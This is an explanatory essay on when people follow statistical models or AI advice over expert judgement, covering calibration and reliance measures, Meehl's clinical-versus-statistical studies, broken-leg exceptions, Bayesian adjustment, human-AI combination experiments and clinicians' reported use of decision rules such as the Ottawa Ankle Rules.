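# Do People Follow Statistical Predictions over Expert Judgement, and Does Calibration Feedback Change It?

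## What it means to rely on a model, and how reliance is measured

A statistical model is any fixed rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, from a short points table to a machine-learning system. Courts, hospitals, schools and child protection agencies use such models to advise the people who make the final decision. The models often predict better than the experts who could use them, yet experts frequently ignore or overrule them. In other settings, people accept automated output with little scrutiny. Research on reliance studies when people do each.

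At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether the agency should investigate a report that a child may be at risk ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a score that workers began seeing in August 2016. Two models estimated, for each child involved, the probability that the agency would place the child outside the home and the probability of another call to the hotline. The software turned these probabilities into ranks from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest as the score. If any child's placement rank reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

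The questions are whether people follow the model, whether feedback on their calibration changes that, and whether the change lasts. For example, when the screen shows 19 and the call sounds minor, does the worker follow the score or her own reading of the call? If someone shows her how often her confident readings have proved right, does she treat the next 19 differently, and does she still do so a year later?

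### Basic terms

Expert judgement is a prediction that a trained person makes by weighing the facts in their head. A risk score is a model's number or category for how likely a bad outcome is. Allegheny's models used administrative records on demographics, earlier welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health, but nothing from the phone call. What the caller told the call worker is therefore private information, meaning facts about a case that the reviewer has and the model does not. Private information is the most obvious good reason to go against a score.

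Reliance is how far a person's final decision moves towards, or agrees with, the model's output because of that output. This causal effect is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, notes that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

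An override is a final decision that goes against the model's recommendation, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody expected Allegheny's call workers to follow the score every time, because predicted risk is only one of several considerations. Others include the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the same family.

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls an override "corrective" if the model was wrong and "detrimental" if the model was right.

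Researchers also name three general tendencies in how people rely on models. Algorithm aversion is giving a model less weight than a human who is no more accurate. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight when it comes from a model than when the same advice comes from a person. Automation bias is accepting automated output without adequate checking.

### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of a person's predictions that prove right. Calibration is how closely that share matches the confidence the person stated beforehand. A more accurate person can be worse calibrated. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge 100 referrals. Anna says she is 70% sure every time and is right on 70, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is also right on 70 but says 90% every time, so he is as accurate as Anna but badly calibrated. Carla says 60% every time and is right on 60, so she is perfectly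 calibrated but less accurate than the other two.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, use the standard measure of overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers, when the result is positive. Ben's overconfidence is 20 percentage points, and Anna's and Carla's are zero.

An average can hide a good deal, though. Say that David is 90% sure on half of his referrals and 50% sure on the other half, and is right on 35 out of 50 in each half. His average confidence is 70% and so is his accuracy, which gives him an overconfidence of zero, even though his confidence carries no information about when he is right. To catch this, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use the expected calibration error. The calculation sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence,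 takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

expected calibration error = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For David this is ½ × |70 − 90| + ½ × |70 − 50| = 20 points, the same as for Ben.

A model, like a person, is well calibrated if placement occurs for about 30% of the families to which it assigns a 30% probability of placement. The Allegheny screen showed a rank and no probability, so a worker who felt "80% sure" had no probability on the screen to compare with their own.

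Calibration matters for reliance because people deciding whether to defer to a model have to weigh their own chance of being right against the model's. If Ben believes he is right on 90 referrals in 100, and the model is right on 80, he will keep his own answers. Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, first alone and then with an AI system's answer in view. Each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. It fits the idea that excess confidence leads people to reject advice, but it cannot show that lowering someone's confidence would make them accept more.

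### Three kinds of feedback

Ben could find out about his problem in several ways, and studies of "feedback" differ a great deal in which one they use.

Outcome feedback means telling Ben after each case what happened. In principle it contains everything he needs, but it comes one case at a time, and a single error at 90% confidence is compatible with good calibration, so he would have to keep his own tally. At a hotline he might not get the outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in another American county, where teams of social workers screened out about 70% of referrals. Some of those families still had a visitor, voluntary services or contact with the police. The rest had no contact at all, so the agency would learn how they fared only if something brought them back to its attention.

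Calibration feedback tallies a person's judgements over many cases and compares their confidence with their accuracy. It might show, for example, that they said 90% but were right 70% of the time. Sieck and Arkes presented the two figures in a bar graph.

Feedback on a model's record covers the model's past performance but not the person's. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, told people solving puzzles that the AI system had been right about 76% of the time. This feedback can also include the model's calibration or the types of case it tends to get wrong.

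Feedback on the model's accuracy and feedback on a person's own accuracy are easy to confuse, but people need both to compare themselves with the model. If Ben learns only that the model is right 80% of the time, he still thinks he is right 90% of the time and has no reason to defer to it. If he learns only that he is right 70% of the time, he knows he is worse than he thought but not whether the model is better. A study that finds no effect from one kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the other, or of giving people both.

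### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's output. It can overstate reliance because people and models often reach the same answer independently. Sieck and Arkes asked students to predict the opinions of prospective jurors. Students who could consult a statistical equation matched it on 80% of trials, but those who did not know it existed still matched it on 75%. Access to the equation therefore raised agreement by five percentage points, which suggests much less reliance than the 80% figure alone.

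*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they choose the model's answer when it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two answers match. To measure it, researchers ask for a first answer, show the model's output, and then ask for a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequence. The "switch fraction" is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer.

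Outside the laboratory, people seldom record what they would have decided without the model, but a comparison group can be used to estimate it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this method to data in which one group decided with AI advice and another without. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the model on a case, and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. The method estimates acceptance for the group and cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

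For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a worker first puts the chance of placement at 20%, sees a model estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. The weight on the advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the model's. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and undefined if her first estimate equals it. Averages need careful reading, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice or from one in which half adopt it fully and half ignore it.

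Agencies mostly have data on the override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers went against. If software recommends 200 investigations and workers decline 50 of them, the rate is 25%. The override rate is one minus the agreement rate, so it has the same weakness of not showing whether the model changed the decision. The workers might have opened most of the other 150 investigations anyway. It also can't be calculated from a score alone, because a score such as 12 out of 20 isn't a recommendation until somebody sets a threshold. Some records also show whether people opened the tool. Grimon and Mills report that the teams in their experiment consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, but this doesn't show how much weight they gave it.

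All of these measures treat the output as a single answer or number. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these methods fit chatbots poorly, because a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, or absorb its framing over a long exchange with no single moment of decision.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Take 100 yes-or-no cases, with invented numbers, in which a person answers alone and a model answers separately.

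| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 19 |

The model is right on 74 of the 100 cases and the person on 62. Both are right on 55 cases and both are wrong on 19, so they agree on 74 and disagree on 26. The number of agreements equals the model's score only by coincidence.

If the person ignores the model completely, the agreement rate is still 74%, but the switching rate is zero. Some measures of overreliance are misleading in the same way. The model errs on 26 cases, and the person gives the same wrong answer on 19 of them, so a researcher who counts every shared error as overreliance would report a rate of 73% for someone who never looked at the model. Raees and Papangelis found that about 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed took this older approach. Newer scoring methods exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start.

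If the person only chooses between their own answer and the model's, their choice affects the result only in the 26 cases where the two disagree. The model is right in 19 of these and the person in 7. Both are right in 55 of the 74 cases where they agree, so always following the model gives 55 + 19 = 74 correct decisions, and always following oneself gives 55 + 7 = 62. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives about 55 + 13 = 68, six fewer than always following the model.

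Even someone who knows their overall accuracy exactly can still overestimate how often they are right when they disagree with the model. The person here is right on 62% of all cases, but the model also gets most of those cases right. When the two disagree, the person is right only 7 times in 26, or 27%. Sieck and Arkes asked some of their participants whether they had been correct at least half the time when they differed from the equation.

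Half is the right threshold because overriding a correct model loses one case and overriding a wrong model gains one. Someone who overrides on 10 disagreements and is right on 5 of them scores 74, the same as the model alone. With 6 right the score is 76, and with 4 right it is 72. Overriding raises the score only for someone who can pick out disagreements on which they are right more than half the time, which a person with useful private information may be able to do.

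So the number of overrides does not determine how good the decisions are. With ten overrides, the score could be anywhere from 64, if the model was right on all ten, to 78, if they include all seven of the model's correctable errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

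Guo and colleagues use this to divide up the loss. Assume that the case files hold enough information to tell all the disagreements apart, so that the best attainable score is 55 + 26 = 81. The person who overrides ten times and scores 72 falls nine points short. Three points are lost by overriding too often, since even a perfect choice of ten overrides would reach only 78. The other six are lost by choosing the wrong ten. Better knowledge of the model's overall accuracy might reduce the number of overrides, but it would not help anyone see in which disagreements to override the model.

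The threshold of one half is also right only if both kinds of error are equally bad, which is doubtful at a child welfare hotline. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, a worker is justified in investigating against a low score whenever she has more than a one-in-five chance of being right, but she needs more than a four-in-five chance to justify closing a case against a high score.

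## Studies comparing formulas with experts, and when an exception is justified

Whether an expert should override a model depends on how often the expert is right when the two disagree. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made this a central question of his field with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers have compared experts with formulas well over a hundred times, and the formula matched or beat the expert in nearly every comparison.

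### Meehl's comparison

Meehl distinguished the kind of information used in a prediction from the way it is combined. An interviewer's impression can go into an equation as a rating, and a clinician can weigh test scores informally. The dispute is only about how to combine the information. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the example of a dental school where an equation predicts that an applicant will do well, but the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school can't follow both predictions, because it has to admit or reject him.

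A fair test gives the expert and the formula the same facts about the same people and counts how often each is right. The researcher must also make sure that the formula's accuracy doesn't come from chance patterns in the sample used to build it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe the usual safeguards. Researchers test the formula on new cases, use a very large sample, or give every fact the same weight so that no weights need to be fitted.

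The earliest comparison dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to predict which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job before, and gave one point for each favourable fact. Two prison psychiatrists classed the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. With ten points as the cut-off for predicting success, the results were:

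| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

Each psychiatrist roughly matched the count on one kind of prediction and did much worse on the other. The comparison also makes the psychiatrists look better than they were, because they left a sizable share of the men undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl, describing the same study, give the sample as 3,000 men, where Recht gives 1,000, and say the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success. They agree with Recht that the count did better overall.

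In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

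A formula can predict well from subjective ratings, as Wittman's 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia illustrates. Wittman's scale was a weighted sum of 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the weights came from judgement and earlier studies. Grove and Meehl reproduce the hit rates for five outcome groups, from full remission to no improvement. Averaged over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also helped judge how each treatment had turned out, which probably inflated their score.

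### The two meta-analyses

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies. Four decades later William Grove and his colleagues searched for every comparison on health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s, and found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The experts included doctors, social workers, parole board members and admissions committees. Grove's team took the median difference in accuracy for each study and called the result decisive if that difference was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct.

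By that standard, formulas predicted better than experts in 64 studies, experts predicted better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The full report, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

So the experts did about as well as the formula in about half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. Grove and Meehl also point out that most of the 136 studies gave the expert more information than the formula, and none gave the formula more. The ties would be stronger evidence of the experts' skill if both had used the same information.

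The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, though Grove had hoped to find areas in which experts do better. Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. Its 92 effect sizes, drawn from 67 studies over 56 years, showed "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In the most stringent set of studies, which gave 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, 52% of those 48 favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available. Grove's search also covered mental health, so the two reviews probably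 share many studies, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews.

### Why formulas do well

Dawes and colleagues describe splitting an expert's judgements into three parts. One is random, as when the same person reads the same file on two days and reaches different answers. Another is what a weighted sum of the facts in the file would reproduce. The third is consistent but doesn't follow any weighted sum, and presumably reflects intuition or a sense of how the facts fit together. Studies that made this split consistently found that only the weighted-sum part was related to what later happened, and that is the only part a formula keeps.

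In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and for overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined their nine separate ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had identified useful information in the slides but failed to combine it into an overall rating that predicted survival.

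The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that formulas with crude equal weights often predict nearly as well as formulas with carefully fitted ones, provided that every fact counts in the right direction. Take two facts about a prisoner, his earlier convictions (c) and his violations of prison rules (v). Put both on a standard scale with a variance of 1, and suppose that the correlation between them is 0.5. One formula counts convictions double and uses 2c + v, while another uses c + v. The correlation between the two scores is

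(2 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) / √[(4 + 1 + 2) × (1 + 1 + 1)] = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98

The two formulas therefore rank prisoners in almost the same order. Even if the two facts were unrelated, the correlation between the scores would be 0.95. Facts about people tend to be correlated, which makes the choice of weights matter even less. For example, a long record and trouble in prison may both come from poor impulse control.

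Given this result, the common worry about borrowing a formula from another clinic is mostly unnecessary, because slightly wrong weights do little damage if the best weights differ slightly between the two places. Equal weights do lose some accuracy, since formulas with fitted weights did better against the experts in the 136 studies than plain sums of raw scores did. No choice of weights can make up for leaving out an important fact.

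### Recht's argument from decision theory

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the comparison. His argument uses the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Sort the people into groups so that everyone in a group has the same recorded facts, x. Let N be the total number of people, nₓ the number in group x, and qₓ the share of that group for whom the outcome occurs. Everyone in the group gets the same prediction, pₓ. If S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), then

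average penalty = Σ (nₓ / N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

where the sum runs over the groups. To make the total as small as possible, make each bracket as small as possible. The best prediction for a group then depends only on the penalty and on qₓ, the group's outcome rate, which means that the best predictor is a statistical rule.

Suppose 100 parolees have identical files and 30 of them will violate parole. Someone who predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who knows that about 30 will fail, but has no information to tell them apart, might pick 30 by feel. On average, the expert will be right about 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, for a total of 58, which is 12 fewer than predicting success for everyone. If the predictions are probabilities scored by squared error, the best prediction for each parolee is 30%.

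The argument holds only if there is a short list of possible outcomes, the facts are in a form that a machine can read, predictions are judged by their average score, and future cases resemble past ones. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general point that the choice of a measure already determines the best procedure. A doctor or judge may care about benefits that the measure leaves out, and the argument is not a reason to follow the formula in those cases.

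The argument also doesn't prove that any actual formula beats any actual expert. The ideal rule uses outcome rates that nobody knows until afterwards. A real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and the estimates can be poor if there are too few cases or too many facts. Only studies like the 136 can show how well real formulas do. The argument also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond x. An expert with private information can split a group that the formula treats as identical, and may then predict better.

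### Limits of the comparisons

Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision and their risk of future crime. The parole board decided 743 cases, followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one, and released 84.7% of the prisoners. After a year, the board considered about a quarter of those released to be failures. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

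The board counted anything from a new crime to a technical breach of parole conditions as failure, so an interviewer who was worried about violence might not accept this outcome as a test of their judgement. The interviewers didn't do much better on a narrower outcome, though. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the seriousness of the crime correlated at 0.27 with the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential and at 0.45 with whether the parolee had used heroin in the past. Convictions are also an incomplete measure, since most offences never reach the record.

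A harder problem is that the researchers could see outcomes only for the prisoners whom the board released. Nobody knows how the other 114 or so would have behaved. If the interviewers had correctly picked out the most dangerous men and kept them in prison, the data would not show their skill. Predictions of violence on psychiatric wards are hard to check for a related reason. Staff who expect a patient to become violent take precautions, which can make a correct prediction look wrong.

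Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new explanation of this kind for every study, without data to support it. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole literature. Sarbin's counsellors, for instance, had no influence over whose grades he could observe. But the reply doesn't settle any single comparison in which the expert's decision determines whose outcome becomes known, as happens in parole, bail and child protection.

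Formulas also go out of date. Recht considers this the most worrying limit, because populations can change faster than anyone updates them. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Dawes and colleagues accept that situations change but deny that this favours experts, because a researcher can update a formula systematically from new results, whereas few clinicians check years later whether their predictions came true. An agency gets this benefit only if it collects the results and updates the formula.

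Finally, a count of correct answers treats all errors as equally harmful. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and diagnostic rules probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who misses fewer diseases may also raise more false alarms, so the better method depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm.

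### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that some facts justify overriding a formula's prediction. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that he has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep the 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but many different rare facts may together affect a good number of cases.

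Grove and Meehl nevertheless argue that experts identify too many broken-leg exceptions. In the studies, experts seldom beat the formula, so their overrides can't usually be right more than half the time. The argument is strongest for the studies that the formula clearly won, because a tie implies that the expert was right in about half of the disagreements.

These disagreements include deliberate exceptions, but often the expert has only weighed the same facts differently or inconsistently. Useful exceptions could be hidden among these ordinary errors. In an invented example of 100 cases, the expert and the formula agree on 70 and are both right on 50 of those. In 6 of the 30 disagreements, the expert has noticed a real "broken leg" and is right 5 times. In the other 24, the expert has only weighed the facts differently and is right 8 times.

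| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The expert, in every case | 50 + 5 + 8 = 63 |
| The formula, in every case | 50 + 1 + 16 = 67 |
| The expert, but without any broken-leg exceptions | 50 + 1 + 8 = 59 |
| The formula, except in the broken-leg cases | 50 + 5 + 16 = 71 |

This expert does worse than the formula even though her exceptions are excellent. If she stopped making exceptions but still weighed the ordinary facts in her head, her score would fall further. The best policy is to follow the formula except in broken-leg cases. Grove and Meehl recommend something close to this, with a high threshold for exceptions, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether experts' deliberate exceptions improve accuracy.

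The threshold for an exception should be high because few facts are as clear as a hip cast. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in one stays at home. By contrast, a parole board that wants to release a high-risk prisoner because he seems to have a supportive new partner is unsure how supportive the partner is and how much a supportive partner reduces crime.

A fact that seems to justify an exception may also be less unusual than it looks. Dawes tested this on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where he planned to reject weak applicants automatically based on grades and test scores. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screen, but he secretly included some who had failed it and had a particular strength that the numbers missed. None of these applicants was rated high enough to have any chance of admission. For each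 of them, another applicant had a comparable strength and better numbers.

When experts believe that a missing fact matters, Dawes and colleagues advise adding it to the formula, where its value can be measured. In their example from intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than such specialists. A hospital can add recurring facts to its formula, but a person will still have to notice a fact that turns up once in ten thousand cases.

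### How far to move a prediction

A reviewer who has a fact that the model lacks can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to adjust the model's probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 70% probability is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33.

Say a model puts the probability that a child will enter foster care at 70%. The caller tells the call worker that the child's grandmother has moved in and is looking after her. Suppose that, among families with this score, 10% of those whose child later enters care have a grandmother in the home, compared with 40% of those whose child does not. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 1/4. Then

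new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (70 / 30) × (1 / 4) = 7 / 12 ≈ 0.58

Odds of 7 to 12 equal a probability of 7/19, or about 37%. Counting families gives the same answer. Of 100 families with a score of 70%, the child will enter care in 70 and won't in 30. A grandmother lives with 7 of the 70 and 12 of the 30, so the child enters care in 7 of the 19 families with a grandmother at home.

The calculation is right only if the model did not already use the evidence. If the model uses data on who lives in the home, the 70% already accounts for the grandmother, and without her it would have been about 90%. A worker who lowers the 70% to 37% then counts her twice. The model may also have no data on the grandmother but use other facts that tend to go with her presence, such as few earlier reports about the family. In that case the 70% partly accounts for her, and the adjustment should be smaller.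 If the likelihood ratio among families with the same record is 1/2, the answer is 54%.

Overturning a prediction takes stronger evidence when the predicted odds are higher. To bring a predicted 70% chance of entering care below 50%, the evidence must be more than 2.3 times as common among children who stay at home as among those who enter care. For a predicted 95% chance, it must be more than 19 times as common. Reviewers seldom have measurements of these ratios, and experts who estimate them from memory can be overconfident in those estimates too.

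Doctors seem to make the double-counting mistake. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), compared radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader. The radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight relative to their own, and they also ignored the overlap between the two. These errors can have opposite effects. If both judgements rest on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a radiologist who ignores this becomes too sure. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In their mathematical model, the value of the AI system's advice depends on what it adds to the information the person already has.

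### Giving advice the same weight every time

The right weight to give a model's advice changes from case to case. A reviewer with no private information should usually adopt the prediction of a more accurate model, but one who has just learned of a broken leg that the model doesn't know about should move far from it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average their own prediction with the model's using roughly constant weights, which they call naive advice weighting.

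A shop manager who always settles halfway between a model's sales prediction and her own might give the model a sensible weight on average, but still rely on it too little for one product and too much for another. For the first product, the model predicts sales of 100 and she guesses 60, with no special knowledge. She settles on 80 when she should have stayed at 100. For the second, the model again predicts 100, but she expects 200 because she knows of a promotion that the model doesn't include. She settles on 150 when she should have gone most of the way to 200.

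Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants in an online experiment an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. People tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25%, because people could better tell when they had information that the algorithm didn't use. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which cut the error by 34%.

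The wording of the question can encourage the same habit. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, another paper in *Management Science*, proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't have, instead of asking for their own forecast. A complete forecast includes the person's random errors about everything, including the facts the algorithm already handles well. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking only for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make such errors.

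These results are encouraging for human judgement, but they come from tasks designed to include useful private information. In a parole hearing, nobody can be sure that the interviewer's extra information is useful.

### When experts see the formula's prediction

In the older studies, experts who could see a formula's answer were less accurate than the formula, even though they could always have followed it. In 1968 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test, and their diagnoses were less accurate than the rule alone.

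Arkes, Dawes and Christensen used a similar task about baseball in 1986. Participants picked the winners of an annual most valuable player award, and they learned that the player whose team had finished higher in the standings won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues describe this as the general pattern but acknowledge that researchers had tested for it in only a few settings.

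*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The review covered 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI system, and in tasks that involved creating content.

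This standard is demanding because a person with AI help can do better than the same person without it and still do worse than the AI system alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights one of the review's examples, in which an AI system working alone detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy and giving people the final say made the results worse. The comparison with unaided people may matter more when deciding whether to give reviewers a tool, but the comparison with the AI system alone is the relevant one when deciding whether to keep a reviewer at all.

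The review covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it provides little direct evidence about the systems of 2026. Where AI systems have since overtaken people at a task, its results give more reason to expect that giving a person the final say will lower accuracy. But most experiments of this kind give participants no information that the AI system lacks, so they can't show what would happen if a person had such information.

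Combining the two answers by a rule avoids part of the problem. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tested a method that weights each judgement by its confidence. On image classification and on forecasting in neuroscience, adding human judgements to those of one or more machines consistently improved performance. The person supplies a judgement and a fixed rule combines the judgements, the same arrangement that worked for Wittman's ratings in 1941. The method depends on confidence carrying some information about accuracy, so an expert who is equally sure of everything would add little.

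Another approach is to divide the cases between people and an AI system. In work on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people respond too little to an AI system's confident predictions, more because they are overconfident in their own information than because they doubt the system. Under the best policy they identified, the AI system decides alone when it is confident, and people decide the uncertain cases after seeing its prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible amount to the benefit of dividing the cases.

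## Surveys and interviews on why experts resist formulas

In 1996, almost seventy years after Burgess's parole study, Grove and Meehl judged that only a minority of practitioners accepted the case for formulas. In surveys and interviews, professionals can report how often they use formulas and why they avoid them. Both kinds of answer need checking, because people can be wrong about what they do and why.

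### How often professionals say they use formulas

The Ottawa Ankle Rules help emergency physicians decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. The physician checks for a few signs, such as tenderness at certain points on the bone, and can skip the X-ray if the patient has none of them. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rules have a sensitivity of 99.4%, so a physician who follows them would X-ray 994 of every 1,000 patients with a fracture.

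Graham, Stiell and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness and use of the Ottawa Ankle and Knee Rules*, surveyed emergency physicians in five countries and received 1,769 replies, a response rate of 57%. More than 70% of the Canadian and British respondents said they used the ankle rules frequently, compared with fewer than a third of the Americans, French and Spanish. Awareness was similar in the United States, Canada and Britain, so it can't explain why the Americans used the rules less. Most physicians in every country agreed that decision rules are meant to improve care and are a convenient source of advice, although the Americans were the least positive. Physicians seem able to approve of decision rules in general without following a particular one.

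Physicians may know that a rule exists without knowing its criteria. In a survey of 74 physicians in Riyadh, reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, 95.9% were familiar with the ankle rules, but only 56.8% correctly identified tenderness at the back edge of the outer ankle bone as one of the criteria. Although 70.3% said they used the rules, only 36.5% applied them consistently.

Researchers can also look for signs of a rule in patients' notes. Kharel and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of five rules for ordering scans and X-rays, and the two methods gave quite different medians:

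| Rule | Clinicians who say they use it | Patients whose notes suggest its use |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 28% | 53% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule (neck) | 56% | 71% |
| NEXUS (neck) | 7% | 77% |
| Ottawa Ankle Rules | 57% | 59% |
| Ottawa Knee Rules | 18% | 58% |

The second column counts patients whose notes mention the clinical signs in the rule. A doctor might record those signs without using the rule, so this measure can overstate reliance in the same way as the agreement rate. The two columns also come from different studies of different clinicians, and the 7% for NEXUS comes from a single survey, so the gaps don't measure how much people misreport. They are still large enough to make any single figure for "use" doubtful.

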